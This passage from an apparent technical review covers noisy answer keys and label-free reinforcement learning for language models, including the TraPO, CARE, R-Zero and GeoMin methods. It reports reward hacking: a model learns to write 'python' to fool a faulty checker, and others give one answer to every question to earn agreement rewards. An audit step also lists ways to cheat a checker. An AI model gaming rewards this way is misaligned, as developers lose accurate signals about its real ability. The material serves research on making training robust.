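Persistent errors alone do not ruin training. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and their share did not grow during training. Zhang found no sign of a trick like writing "python" that worked from task to task, though the experiment cannot rule out that larger models trained for longer might find one. Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies, similarly conclude that the harm depends mainly on whether the model can find an error and reproduce it. Their evidence comes mostly from one family of models, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model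 used Qwen.

### When correct attempts still come out ahead

For errors that fall at random, a simple rule gives the direction of learning. It comes from Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*. Suppose that a share $a$ of the attempts at a question are correct. The checker accepts correct attempts with probability $T$, the true positive rate, and wrong ones with probability $F$, the false positive rate. The average reward is

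$$\bar r=aT+(1-a)F$$

A correct attempt earns $T$ on average, which exceeds $\bar r$ by $(1-a)(T-F)$. A wrong attempt earns $F$, which falls short of $\bar r$ by $a(T-F)$. GRPO divides both differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$. The average advantage of correct attempts minus that of wrong ones is therefore

$$\frac{(1-a)(T-F)+a(T-F)}{\sigma}=\frac{T-F}{\sigma}$$

Training favours correct attempts only if $J=T-F$ is positive. If $J$ is zero, training favours neither correct nor incorrect attempts, and if $J$ is negative, accuracy falls.

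A poor checker might accept 70% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones, so that $J$ is 0.5. If half the attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.50. Correct attempts then get an average advantage of +0.50 and wrong ones get −0.50, so the model improves.

The sail problem from the single-problem experiments has a wrong key, which makes $J$ negative. Before training, 57.8% of the model's attempts were correct and 6.3% gave the key's answer, 12.8. A checker that strictly follows the key accepts no correct attempts, so $T$ is zero. It accepts 6.3 of every 42.2 wrong attempts, so $F$ is 0.15 and $J$ is −0.15. Correct attempts get an average advantage of −0.26 and wrong ones get +0.36. Training on this problem teaches the model to answer 12.8, even though it also raised the model's scores elsewhere by teaching it to finish its answers.

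The same calculation gives $T = 0$ for every question whose only gold answer is wrong, so $J$ is zero if the model never produces that answer and negative if it does. A key that is 90% correct can look safe on average while one question in ten trains the model towards a wrong answer.

Rad and colleagues also derive the speed of learning. If $p$ is the probability of a wrong attempt and $\eta$ is the learning rate, then

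$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

They conclude that noise changes how fast the model learns but not the level it eventually reaches, and that training with $J=0.5$ takes about twice as many steps. Their equation implies a larger slowdown for the last few errors. Cutting wrong attempts from 50% to 10% takes about 2.4 times as long with the poor checker as with a perfect one, and cutting them from 50% to 1% takes about five times as long. Noise therefore lowers the final score when the training budget is fixed.

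In Gupta and Joshi's experiments, a small Qwen model learning to program improved when $J$ was positive and got worse when $J$ was negative. But at $J=0.3$, the model finished at 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

The derivation assumes that rewards are all-or-nothing, that each update is small, that the model sometimes answers correctly, and that random variation between groups averages out. It also assumes that the chance of a wrong reward depends only on whether the attempt is correct. The "python" fault violates this last assumption. The checker with this fault accepted every correct answer, so $T$ was 1 and $J$ could never be negative, yet the model collapsed.

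For example, suppose ordinary attempts are correct 60% of the time and earn an average reward of 0.6, while attempts that mention "python" are correct 5% of the time but always earn a reward of 1. The model learns to mention "python", and its accuracy falls from 60% towards 5%. A positive $J$ is necessary, but it does not make a checker safe if the model can find a way to earn the reward with wrong answers.

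### Auditing a key before training

An audit has to estimate how many answers are wrong and look for faults that a model could exploit. The following procedure combines methods from several of these studies.

1. Draw a random sample from each source of questions. If $n$ items contain no errors, the true error rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Zhu and Kang found no mistakes in their last sample of 100 machine judgements, which put the error rate below 3%. Getting below 1% takes about 300 clean items. If 30 of 300 items are wrong, the estimate is 10%, give or take about 3.4 points.
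2. Have two people review each item. The first solves the problem without seeing the key and notes every acceptable answer. The second checks any proposed correction, and a third settles disagreements. Zhu and Kang used a similar system of correction and verification for the database questions, and only two of the 600 needed a third person. At $90 an hour and 20 minutes per review, checking 300 items twice costs $18,000.
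3. Test the comparison rule with rewritten answers. If the key says 1/2, the checker should accept 0.5 and reject 0.05. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, used such rewrites to find errors without human judges. Four common set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same equivalent answers. One also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.
4. Try to cheat the checker. Submit an empty response, a box with nothing in it, a list of every plausible answer, and a program that returns the expected outputs without doing the work.
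5. Sample attempts from the model that will be trained, and judge some that the checker accepts and some that it rejects. This gives $T$ and $F$ for that model. For programming tasks, Zhang ran 16 attempts per task through the stricter tests before training. The tasks where wrong programs got through were largely the same ones that later paid out wrong rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of those rewards.

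If the sample contains too many errors, experts can re-check only part of the key, starting with questions where the model's attempts increasingly agree on an answer that differs from the key. Yang and colleagues found that early in training, the model's most common answer became more accurate even on questions with wrong labels. Automatically replacing suspect labels with that answer raised the average score from 36.1 to 44.9 when half the labels were wrong. But the most common answer can also be wrong, and using it as the label then adds a persistent error to the key.

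Auditing has to continue during training because the model's attempts change. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the training record alone (attempts, rewards and everything computed from them) cannot reveal wrong answers that the checker accepts. The record would look the same whether all the accepted answers were correct or some were wrong, so somebody has to judge correctness independently.

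Suppose the checker accepts 50% of attempts and 10% of those are wrong, so 45% of all attempts are accepted and correct. Later it accepts 60%, but 30% of those are wrong. The reward has risen by ten percentage points, while the share of attempts that are accepted and correct has fallen to 42%. If 5% of accepted attempts were wrong, a regular hand check of 50 of them would have a 92% chance of catching at least one error each time.

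Some patterns in the training record are still good reasons to check for errors sooner. When Zhu and Kang trained on wrong answers instead of correct ones, the average reward was about two and a half times as high, the model's outputs became less varied, and its answers were 5 to 24% shorter. A sudden increase in the use of one phrase or format is another warning. The clearest sign is a training reward that keeps rising while accuracy stalls or falls on a separate set of audited questions.

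A developer with a slower but reliable checker can also use it for some of the training steps. Egashira and colleagues found that using one every ten steps was enough to keep accuracy rising in the runs where it had levelled off. To prevent the "python" collapse, they had to use it every second step. Even then, the faulty checker usually still accepted almost everything, because the model learned to combine the trick with correct work.

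## Training on questions with no gold answers

A developer with thousands of questions and no answer key can still run RLVR by rewarding the model for matching pseudo-labels, which are answers that the model itself produced and the developer treats as gold. Pseudo-labels take no expert time, and early in training they often work about as well as a real key. On large sets of questions, however, most runs eventually make the model worse at solving problems, as its answers become more consistent but less accurate.

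### Rewards from agreement and from confidence

One kind of reward comes from agreement among rollouts. The model attempts a question $G$ times, a program extracts the final answers $a_1,\dots,a_G$, and the most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label $\hat a$:

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{j=1}^{G}\mathbf 1[a_j=a],\qquad r_i=\mathbf 1[a_i=\hat a]$$

Here $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. Suppose eight rollouts on the babysitting problem end in 10, 10, 10, 10, 12, 12, 600 and 0.20. The majority vote picks 10, the four rollouts that gave it earn a reward of one, and GRPO continues as it would with a gold answer. If most of the rollouts had paid Weng for a full hour, the vote would have picked 12 and rewarded that instead. (The literature says "majority" even when the winning answer has less than half the votes.)

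In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a test's questions, without the answers, and then gave them that test. They sampled 64 responses per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, and its average over four tests rose from 31.1% to 54.9%. But its accuracy on GPQA fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, and Mistral-Nemo's accuracy on AIME fell from 0.8% to zero.

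The other kind of reward comes from the model's own confidence. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a measure called self-certainty:

$$\text{self-certainty}(s\mid q)=-\frac{1}{n|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{v\in V}\log\big(|V|\,P_\theta(v\mid q,s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\big)$$

The response $s$ has $n$ tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary $V$ of $|V|$ tokens. Self-certainty is zero if the model assigns every possible next token the same probability, and it rises as the probabilities become more uneven. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, an even split scores 0 and a 90–10 split scores 0.51. Related methods reward low entropy, which also means that the probability is concentrated on a few tokens.

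Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the MATH problems with each kind of reward. Its score on MATH500 rose from 54.4% to 63.6% with either gold answers or a majority vote, and to 61.2% with self-certainty. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, self-certainty raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while gold answers lowered it to 8.5%. The researchers attribute the difference to self-certainty rewarding the whole response, so that the model practises explaining its steps, whereas gold answers reward only the result.

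### Why voting strengthens existing beliefs

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what a majority vote does to the model's answers. Each round of training tries to raise the expected reward, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the model at the start of the round. If training in a round ran until it could improve no further, it would multiply the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one. Responses that end in the majority answer have $r=1$, so their probabilities grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ before rescaling. The others have $r=0$ and get no such boost. If $p$ is the total probability of the majority answer, its new value is

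$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}$$

With $\beta=1$, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and then 93% over three rounds. The formula has no term for correctness, so this happens whether the answer is right or wrong. A larger $\beta$ only slows the rise. With $\beta=5$, the answer reaches 45% after the first round.

Real training takes small steps instead of going straight to the optimum, so it moves in the same direction more slowly. He and colleagues prove that $p$ approaches one if the majority answer never changes and every update raises its probability. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already reached a similar conclusion for voting. He and colleagues extend the analysis to confidence rewards, which also make the model more certain of responses it already favours.

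Sampling more rollouts fixes only some of the errors in the vote. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates cases where the model's most common answer is wrong from cases where a small sample misses the most common answer. Suppose the model gives the correct answer to the babysitting problem, 10, in 60% of attempts and 12 in the rest. A vote among three rollouts gives 12 about 35% of the time, and a vote among 64 does so about 5% of the time. If the model instead answers 12 in 60% of attempts, a larger vote makes the wrong label more likely.

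To see whether training corrects answers, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 maths problems, with a reward for low entropy. In 22 runs, training did not change whether the model's most likely response was correct. In two of the other three, the response went from wrong to right, and in one from right to wrong.

### How accuracy can still rise

After TTRL training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy on AMC, a set of American competition problems, was more than 20 points above what majority voting had achieved before training. Voting must therefore do more than strengthen each question's first majority answer, because that alone could not raise accuracy above that of the original model's votes.

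Zuo and colleagues explain part of this with what they call a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. When a pseudo-label was wrong, the model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from it too, so they correctly received no reward.

The 92% is only about five points better than rejecting every attempt, which would have been right about 87% of the time because the model's accuracy was 12.9%. The measure that matters is $J$, the acceptance rate for correct attempts minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. A wrong pseudo-label always makes $J$ negative, because correct attempts are rejected and the model's own wrong answer is accepted. Training then pushes the model towards that answer.

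A better explanation is that training on one question changes how the model answers others. In many cases, the model probably just learned to finish its responses within the token limit. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest of MATH500's five difficulty levels, lower than on the next three levels, and its responses there averaged 2,339 tokens against a limit of 3,072. After TTRL, it scored 71.2% on that level, and its responses averaged 624 tokens. Its overall score reached 73.0%, compared with 65.4% when the same model was rewarded for any readable final answer in the single-problem experiments described earlier.

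Finishing answers does not explain all of the improvement. DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek had already trained on long reasoning traces, rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024, or about five more of the 30 problems.

### Early gains, then collapse

He et al. compared majority votes with gold answers by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO maths problems. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on gold answers on three competition tests. Then accuracy fell while agreement among the rollouts kept rising, a pattern known as collapse. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts for five rewards, and nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. A run that combined the most stable choices lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

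Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had seen the same thing with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On the DAPO problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training with gold answers kept improving it. When accuracy collapsed, the reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question.

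A model that gives the same answer to every question gets the maximum reward, because all its rollouts agree, and this is easier to learn than mathematics. Rahman and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions. When asked how to prepare a sucrose solution, the model correctly calculated that 68.4 grams were needed, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a question about a spinning wheel, and both responses got full reward.

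Other rewards fail in other ways. He and colleagues compared five of them on the same model:

| Reward | How the model fails | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slowly at first, then the same answer to every question | Agreement near 100%, with one answer recurring across unrelated questions |
| Self-certainty | Gradual loss of accuracy | Falling scores on a few questions with gold answers |
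| Probability of the whole response | Very short answers | Falling response length |
| Low entropy, over tokens or the whole response | Repeated text | Repeated phrases and falling entropy |

The formulas explain the failures in the last two rows. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so ten tokens at 90% each give 35%, while 100 tokens give 0.003%. Short responses therefore get higher rewards. The entropy rewards use the average entropy over tokens, which a model can lower by repeating a phrase, since each repetition is easy to predict.

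Some changes to the voting method delay or prevent collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) has the model answer both the original question and a rephrased version, and uses the vote on each version to label the other. This worked better than training on both versions with ordinary votes, so the benefit did not come only from having more questions. A second variant takes pseudo-labels from a source separate from the model being updated, and remained stable on two datasets where ordinary voting collapsed.

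### Why large sets of questions collapse

The number of questions affected whether training stayed stable. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems. Training remained stable on sets of up to 128 problems but collapsed on sets of 512 or more. The outcomes at 32 and 512 problems each held in all three repeat runs.

Small training sets were safe even when the majority votes were wrong. In one run, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was nearly always incorrect. Training made the model certain of these wrong answers, yet its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose. They suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the model's KL divergence from the original was 0.057, about half the divergence after training on 512 problems.

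The sharpening formula treats each question separately, so it cannot explain why the babysitting and sucrose problems both end at 0. It predicts that the first will settle on 10 or 12 and the second on some number of grams. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes that collapse spreads through parameters that many questions share.

Ding's simplest model has $N$ questions with two possible answers each, plus and minus. The model's preference for plus on question $i$ is

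$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

The number $u_i$ affects only that question, $v$ affects all of them, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. In a language model, $v$ could be a general tendency to answer 0. The probability of answering plus is $p=\sigma(z_i)$, with the logistic function $\sigma$ from before. If the model votes among three samples, the average push on $z_i$ from training on that question is

$$F(z_i)=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

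This is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below, so training on a single question moves the model towards its current majority answer, as He and colleagues found. But training on $N$ questions uses each one in only $1/N$ of the steps, so $u_i$ changes slowly, while $v$ is updated at every step.

If half the questions lean towards plus and half towards minus, the pushes on $v$ cancel out on average. Random sampling will still give one side a slight lead, which shifts every question a little in that direction. Questions on which the model is undecided, with $p$ between 0.21 and 0.79, amplify the shift. Once the model is confident, they resist it. Collapse is therefore a race between the shared shift and the growing confidence on each question, and a larger set gives the shift more time. The critical number of questions is about

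$$N_c\approx\frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\big(F^\star/F(a)\big)}$$

Here $a$ is the size of the initial preference, $F^\star\approx0.096$ is the largest value of $F$, and Ding measured the constant 2.6 in simulations. If the model starts with 62% probability on its preferred answers, $a$ is 0.5 and $F(a)$ is 0.058. With $\lambda=0.1$, the formula gives about 500 questions, and the simulations gave 536. Doubling $\lambda$ reduces the formula's estimate to about 125.

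Ding's account agrees with He and colleagues about what happens to a single question but explains collapse differently. He and colleagues attribute collapse to a mismatch between the model's confidence and its correctness. In Ding's simulations, 80% of the initial majority answers were correct, and accuracy still fell to 50% when the set was too large. He and colleagues' proof also assumes that majority answers never change, whereas many of them flip in a collapse. On Ding's account, confidence protects against collapse better than accurate votes do, which fits the run on 32 problems that stayed safe despite wrong votes. This may also help explain why a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning traces kept over 80% of its rewards accurate throughout a run on DAPO, while a base model of the same size collapsed by step 200.

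Ding then tested a small neural network that judges which half of a six-digit input has the larger sum, training it briefly with labels and then without them. A version built so that shared shifts cancel never collapsed, and adding a shared shift back made it collapse, which is good evidence for the mechanism in this network. Forecasts of collapse based on the network before the label-free stage were right in 71% of cases, no better than always forecasting collapse, and usually underestimated the risk. A bonus for balanced answers stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance.

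Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so developers cannot yet use the formula to work out how many questions are safe. The formula gives them reason to try starting with questions on which the model is already confident, or training in small batches, but nobody has shown that either works.

### Models that write their own questions

Some methods do without a collection of questions as well. In Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, two copies of one model take turns training. The first, the Challenger, writes maths questions. The second, the Solver, answers each one ten times and takes a majority vote. If a share $\hat p$ of its answers match the vote, the Challenger earns

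$$1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|$$

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the batch. It therefore earns most when the Solver's answers split evenly, and nothing when they all agree. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver trains on those where between three and seven of its ten answers matched the vote.

Three rounds of this training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven maths tests from 42.6 to about 49.1. Training on questions from an untrained Challenger raised it to 45.0, so roughly a third of the gain did not depend on the Challenger learning to write good questions.

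The gains then reversed. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round and the 4-billion one after three. As the questions got harder, the share of correct pseudo-labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, judged against answers from GPT-4o. But wrong labels did not fully explain the decline, because in a separate check the smallest model began to decline with about 71% of its labels correct, while the 4-billion one was still improving at 49%.

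Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, continued R-Zero for ten rounds. In their evaluation, Qwen3-4B-Base started at 46.2, peaked at 49.1 in round three and fell to 34.6 by round ten. They traced much of the decline to bad questions. A question such as "Weng babysat for 50 minutes. What did she earn?" can't be answered without her hourly rate, but a vote still gives it a label. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

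R-Zero's filter makes this worse. The Solver's answers to an impossible question tend to vary, so the question looks usefully difficult. The filter also discards clear questions that the Solver always answers the same way. After filtering, only 27.6% of the fifth-round questions were valid. To test the effect, Li and colleagues trained the model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, then trained it again from the start with those 507 repaired. The repairs raised the final average from 46.5 to 49.9.

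The questions also became repetitive. In the fifth round, three types of question made up 59.5% of a sample. The penalty for similar wording did not detect this because the Challenger could change the names, numbers and phrasing while keeping the same calculation.

Li and colleagues' method, R-Quest, teaches the Solver to reject invalid questions and checks whether new questions repeat the same task. It scored above R-Zero's best in every round and reached 51.9 in round ten. But R-Quest needs a stronger model at the start, because the Solver first learned to spot invalid questions from labels written by GPT-5.6-Sol. *R-Diverse* (2026), which targets repetition, reports that its scores rose steadily over five rounds to 52.6, while R-Zero's fell to 42.9. When Li and colleagues ran R-Diverse themselves, its best average was 49.8, only 0.7 points above R-Zero's.

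A few rounds may still be useful preparation for training on real answers. Huang and colleagues found that a model trained with R-Zero and then on labelled maths problems scored 2.35 points higher than one trained only on the labelled problems.

### When to train without a key

Training without gold answers is safest when adapting a model to a small set of questions it has to answer. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 without their answers. The model's accuracy rose on those problems and on AIME 2024, and the model did not collapse.

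However, the saving on such a set is modest. At $100 each, gold answers cost $4,000 for 40 questions and $12,800 for 128. Voting on a small set makes most sense when experts can't answer the questions, or when new sets arrive too often for anyone to label them.

Larger training sets offer larger savings if the developer stops training before accuracy falls. Gold answers to all of the roughly 17,000 DAPO problems would cost $1.7 million. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on that set without gold answers, and its accuracy peaked at about double the starting level. That peak was 75% of the final accuracy of gold-answer training, or roughly 60% of the improvement. They used a small set of labelled questions to find the peak, and labelling 300 questions would cost $30,000.

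The timing of collapse can also help a developer choose between base models. He et al. measured the collapse step of seven models, meaning the point in majority-vote training at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct. Models that lasted longer also gained more on AIME 2024 from ordinary RLVR. The measurements took 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for full training runs. Three models collapsed within 22 steps and four lasted at least 112, so the test separated weak candidates from strong ones. With so few models, it is less certain that the test can rank two strong candidates.

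Measuring the collapse step exactly as He and colleagues define it requires gold answers, because they define a correct reward as one that matches the reward from a gold answer. They nevertheless say that this test needs none. A developer without gold answers could watch for the sudden jump in reward and KL divergence that Shafayat and colleagues saw, although nobody has shown that this ranks models equally well.

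Proponents of these methods can fairly reply that bringing out existing ability is often all a developer wants. Zhao and colleagues argue that pretrained models have more of this ability than people had recognised. A model that solves a problem in 40% of attempts is of little use to a customer, and raising that to 93% may make it worth selling. A developer could instead take a vote among responses to each customer's question, but would then pay for dozens of responses per question. Much of the gain from gold answers also comes from existing ability, as the single-problem experiments showed. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH500 questions with and without their answers, the model improved almost equally in both runs, so an answer key for those questions would have added almost nothing.

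The reply holds where the model's most common answer is usually right, and a developer needs some gold answers to check that. At the same price, checking the most common answers to 100 random questions costs $10,000. If 80 are right, the share that is right across all the questions is probably between 72% and 88%. That share would probably be far lower for questions about the insurer's unpublished claims rules, because the model has never seen them. Its rollouts might still agree, perhaps on what most insurers do, and training would then make the model more confident in the wrong rule.

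## Combining a few gold answers with many unlabelled questions

A developer who can afford gold answers to only some questions can use majority votes for the rest. The gold answers help prevent the collapse that eventually ruins most training on votes alone. Wrong votes still harm training, so the better methods also select which votes to trust and sometimes which questions to send to an expert. With a tenth to a fifth of the labels, these methods often nearly match training on a full answer key, though the labelled questions alone usually produce most of the improvement.

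### Why mixing the two rewards adds little

The simplest version rewards a rollout for matching the gold answer if its question has one, and for matching the majority vote if not.

Gold answers help correct bad habits that spread across questions. Suppose a model has begun to answer 0 to everything, as in the collapses described earlier. On the babysitting problem, whose gold answer is 10, rollouts that end in 10 get a positive advantage and those that end in 0 get a negative one, which weakens the model's tendency to answer 0. This works only while some rollouts are still correct, because a group with no correct rollouts gives no update.

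Gold answers help much less with mistakes that are specific to one question. For example, knowing what Weng earned will not correct a voted answer that is wrong about one of the insurer's claims rules.

*TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much it helps to simply mix unlabelled questions with labelled ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 39.4 on six maths tests after training on 1,000 labelled questions. Adding 3,000 unlabelled questions with majority-vote rewards gave 39.2. The best of three confidence rewards gave 40.0, a gain of 0.6 points over the labelled questions alone.

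Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, found that mixing gold answers with votes could do harm. When they used gold answers for a random 20% of questions and votes for the rest, most runs collapsed. Training on the labelled questions alone worked better. In another experiment, they used the full answer key to remove every question with a wrong vote, and training became stable. Wrong votes therefore seem to have caused most of the damage, although removing those questions also made the training set smaller.

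### TraPO: trusting votes that improve like labelled questions

TraPO, the method that Yang and Zhu's team proposed, decides which votes to trust by watching how the model learns:

1. In every pass through the data, the model attempts each question eight times, whether or not the question has a label.
2. For a labelled question, the program records the pass rate. For an unlabelled one, it records the share of rollouts that agree with the majority vote.
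3. During a warm-up of about eight passes, only the labelled questions change the model's weights.
4. After the warm-up, the program compares each unlabelled question's record with the average record of the labelled ones.
5. It admits the most similar 10% of unlabelled questions, plus any others above a similarity threshold. These join the training with their votes as pseudo-labels, and their records join the average.

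Step 4 assumes that real progress on labelled questions carries over to similar unlabelled ones. If agreement on an unlabelled question rises as the model improves on the labelled ones, the model is probably converging on the right answer. In the researchers' analysis, accuracy was more than 40% higher on the most similar tenth of questions than on the least similar tenth.

The similarity between an unlabelled record $u_1,\dots,u_t$ and the average record $v_1,\dots,v_t$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

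$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\sum_j u_jv_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j u_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2}}$$

If the labelled average rises through 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, an unlabelled question that rises through 0.25, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.65 scores 0.997. But a question that falls from 0.9 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 still scores 0.81, because all the numbers are positive. The published threshold is 0.4, so anyone who implements the formula as written should check how many questions pass.

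| Training set for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six maths tests | Three general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| 45,000 unlabelled, best label-free method in maths | 38.3 | 48.4 |
| 1,000 labelled | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 42.6 | 56.1 |
| 4,000 labelled | 43.1 | 56.7 |
| 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 45.6 | 59.7 |
| 45,000 labelled | 45.5 | 57.3 |

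With 1,000 labels plus unlabelled questions, TraPO scored 4.3 points higher than the best label-free method, but training on the 1,000 labels alone also beat that method. Adding the unlabelled questions raised the score by 3.2 points with 1,000 labels and by 2.5 points with 4,000.

According to the abstract, TraPO with 4,000 labels outperformed training with 45,000 labels on all benchmarks. In the detailed results, however, it was behind on AIME 2024 (24.3 against 25.1) and AMC (60.0 against 62.0), and level on a third test. Its overall lead in maths is 0.1 points, which is smaller than the variation of about 0.4 across three repeat runs of the smaller version. The two are best treated as tied in maths, though TraPO has a clearer lead on the general tests.

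TraPO is also sensitive to its settings. Admitting the most similar half of the unlabelled questions instead of the most similar tenth lowered the maths average from 42.6 to 38.5, which is below the result from training on the 1,000 labels alone.

### CARE: choosing which answers to buy

TraPO starts with a fixed set of labels. CARE, from Wang and Lu's team, instead selects questions to label during training, much as active learning does for fine-tuning. It looks for questions where a gold answer would change the training update most.

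Let $A$ be the list of advantages that a question's rollouts would get with the gold answer, and $\tilde A$ the list they get with the majority vote. The score is the distance between the two lists:

$$\text{score}=\lVert A-\tilde A\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{G}(A_i-\tilde A_i)^2}$$

Suppose eight rollouts on the babysitting problem give 12 five times, 10 twice and 600 once. The vote picks 12, which is wrong.

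| Answer | Rollouts | Advantage with the vote | Advantage with the gold answer | Squared difference, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | +0.77 | −0.58 | 1.83 |
| 10 | 2 | −1.29 | +1.73 | 9.14 |
| 600 | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 | 0.51 |

The squared differences add up to 27.9, so the score is about 5.3. The highest possible score for eight rollouts is 5.7, which occurs when every rollout outside the majority is right.

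If the three other rollouts are wrong too, the gold answer makes all eight rewards zero, and so all the advantages. The score is then the length of $\tilde A$ alone, √8 or about 2.8. The gold answer would stop the model from learning the wrong answer, 12, but would not teach it the correct answer, 10. The developer could drop the question instead and get the same benefit without paying for a label. If the vote is right, the score is zero and a label would change nothing.

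Calculating the score exactly requires the gold answer, which the developer has not bought yet. CARE therefore trains two small classifiers on the labels it has already acquired. They use the model's internal activations, the length of its responses and the way its answers are distributed. In each batch:

1. The first classifier estimates how likely each vote is to be right. The most reliable quarter of questions keep their votes, with their advantages scaled down by that probability. (For the smallest model, the researchers kept a tenth.)
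2. For the other questions, the second classifier estimates how many rollouts outside the majority are right. That number determines the score if the vote is wrong.
3. The questions with the highest expected scores go to the annotators, up to the labelling budget.
4. The rest of the batch plays no part in the update.

Wang and colleagues tested CARE on maths and on puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, with a labelling budget of 20%.

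| Model and task | Before | Votes only | Random 20% labelled, votes for the rest | CARE, 20% | All labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, maths | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Phi-4-mini, maths | 15.6 | 26.3 | 26.2 | 30.1 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, puzzles | 4.5 | 26.3 | 29.6 | 85.3 | 90.2 |
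| Qwen3-8B, puzzles | 12.4 | 9.4 | 10.5 | 91.0 | 92.7 |
| Phi-4-mini, puzzles | 9.5 | 24.4 | 22.9 | 40.0 | 41.3 |

Much of this success seems to come from discarding bad votes. The researchers also tried labelling the questions with the highest true scores, which they could calculate from the answer key, while keeping votes for the rest. With Qwen3-4B, this reached 35.0 in maths, against 37.1 for CARE, which had to estimate the scores but dropped the doubtful questions. To test the simpler selection methods more fairly, the researchers trained only on the questions each method chose to label. CARE still beat most of these methods, but not all.

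The 20% budget is a share of visits to questions, and the maths runs went through 17,398 questions twice, which makes about 7,000 requests for labels. If every request were for a different question, annotators would have to answer 40% of the questions. At $100 each, the labels would cost up to $700,000, compared with $1.74 million for the whole set.

CARE would also be difficult to use without a stored answer key, because the developer would have to keep pausing training while experts supplied gold answers. A maths run with Qwen3-4B took about 22 hours, or roughly 2.4 minutes for each batch of 64 questions, and CARE would need about 13 gold answers per batch. In the experiment, a stored key supplied them instantly.

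Choosing the questions before training avoids these pauses. The best such method in the DE-Venus comparison ranks questions by how often the model seems to reconsider its reasoning, then has experts label a small sample to set the cut-offs. It drops the questions the model has probably mastered, labels the middle group by vote, and sends the most uncertain group to experts. The earlier figure of 29.3% labelled comes from this method, which beat full supervision in maths by 0.3 points.

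### GeoMin and the DE-Venus comparison

TraPO can reject good votes because progress on a single question is often uneven. *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's internal activations at the end of each rollout. For the first 100 steps, the model trains only on labelled questions, and the method records the typical direction of the activations separately for correct and wrong rollouts. For the next 300 steps, the model also trains on an unlabelled question if the rollouts behind its majority vote resemble correct ones and the others resemble wrong ones.

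In their test, about 90% of the votes that GeoMin admitted were right, and it found 88.5% of the reliable votes. TraPO's admitted votes were right 82% of the time, but it found only 12.3% of the reliable ones. (That is surprisingly strict for such a lenient formula, so the code may apply the threshold differently.)

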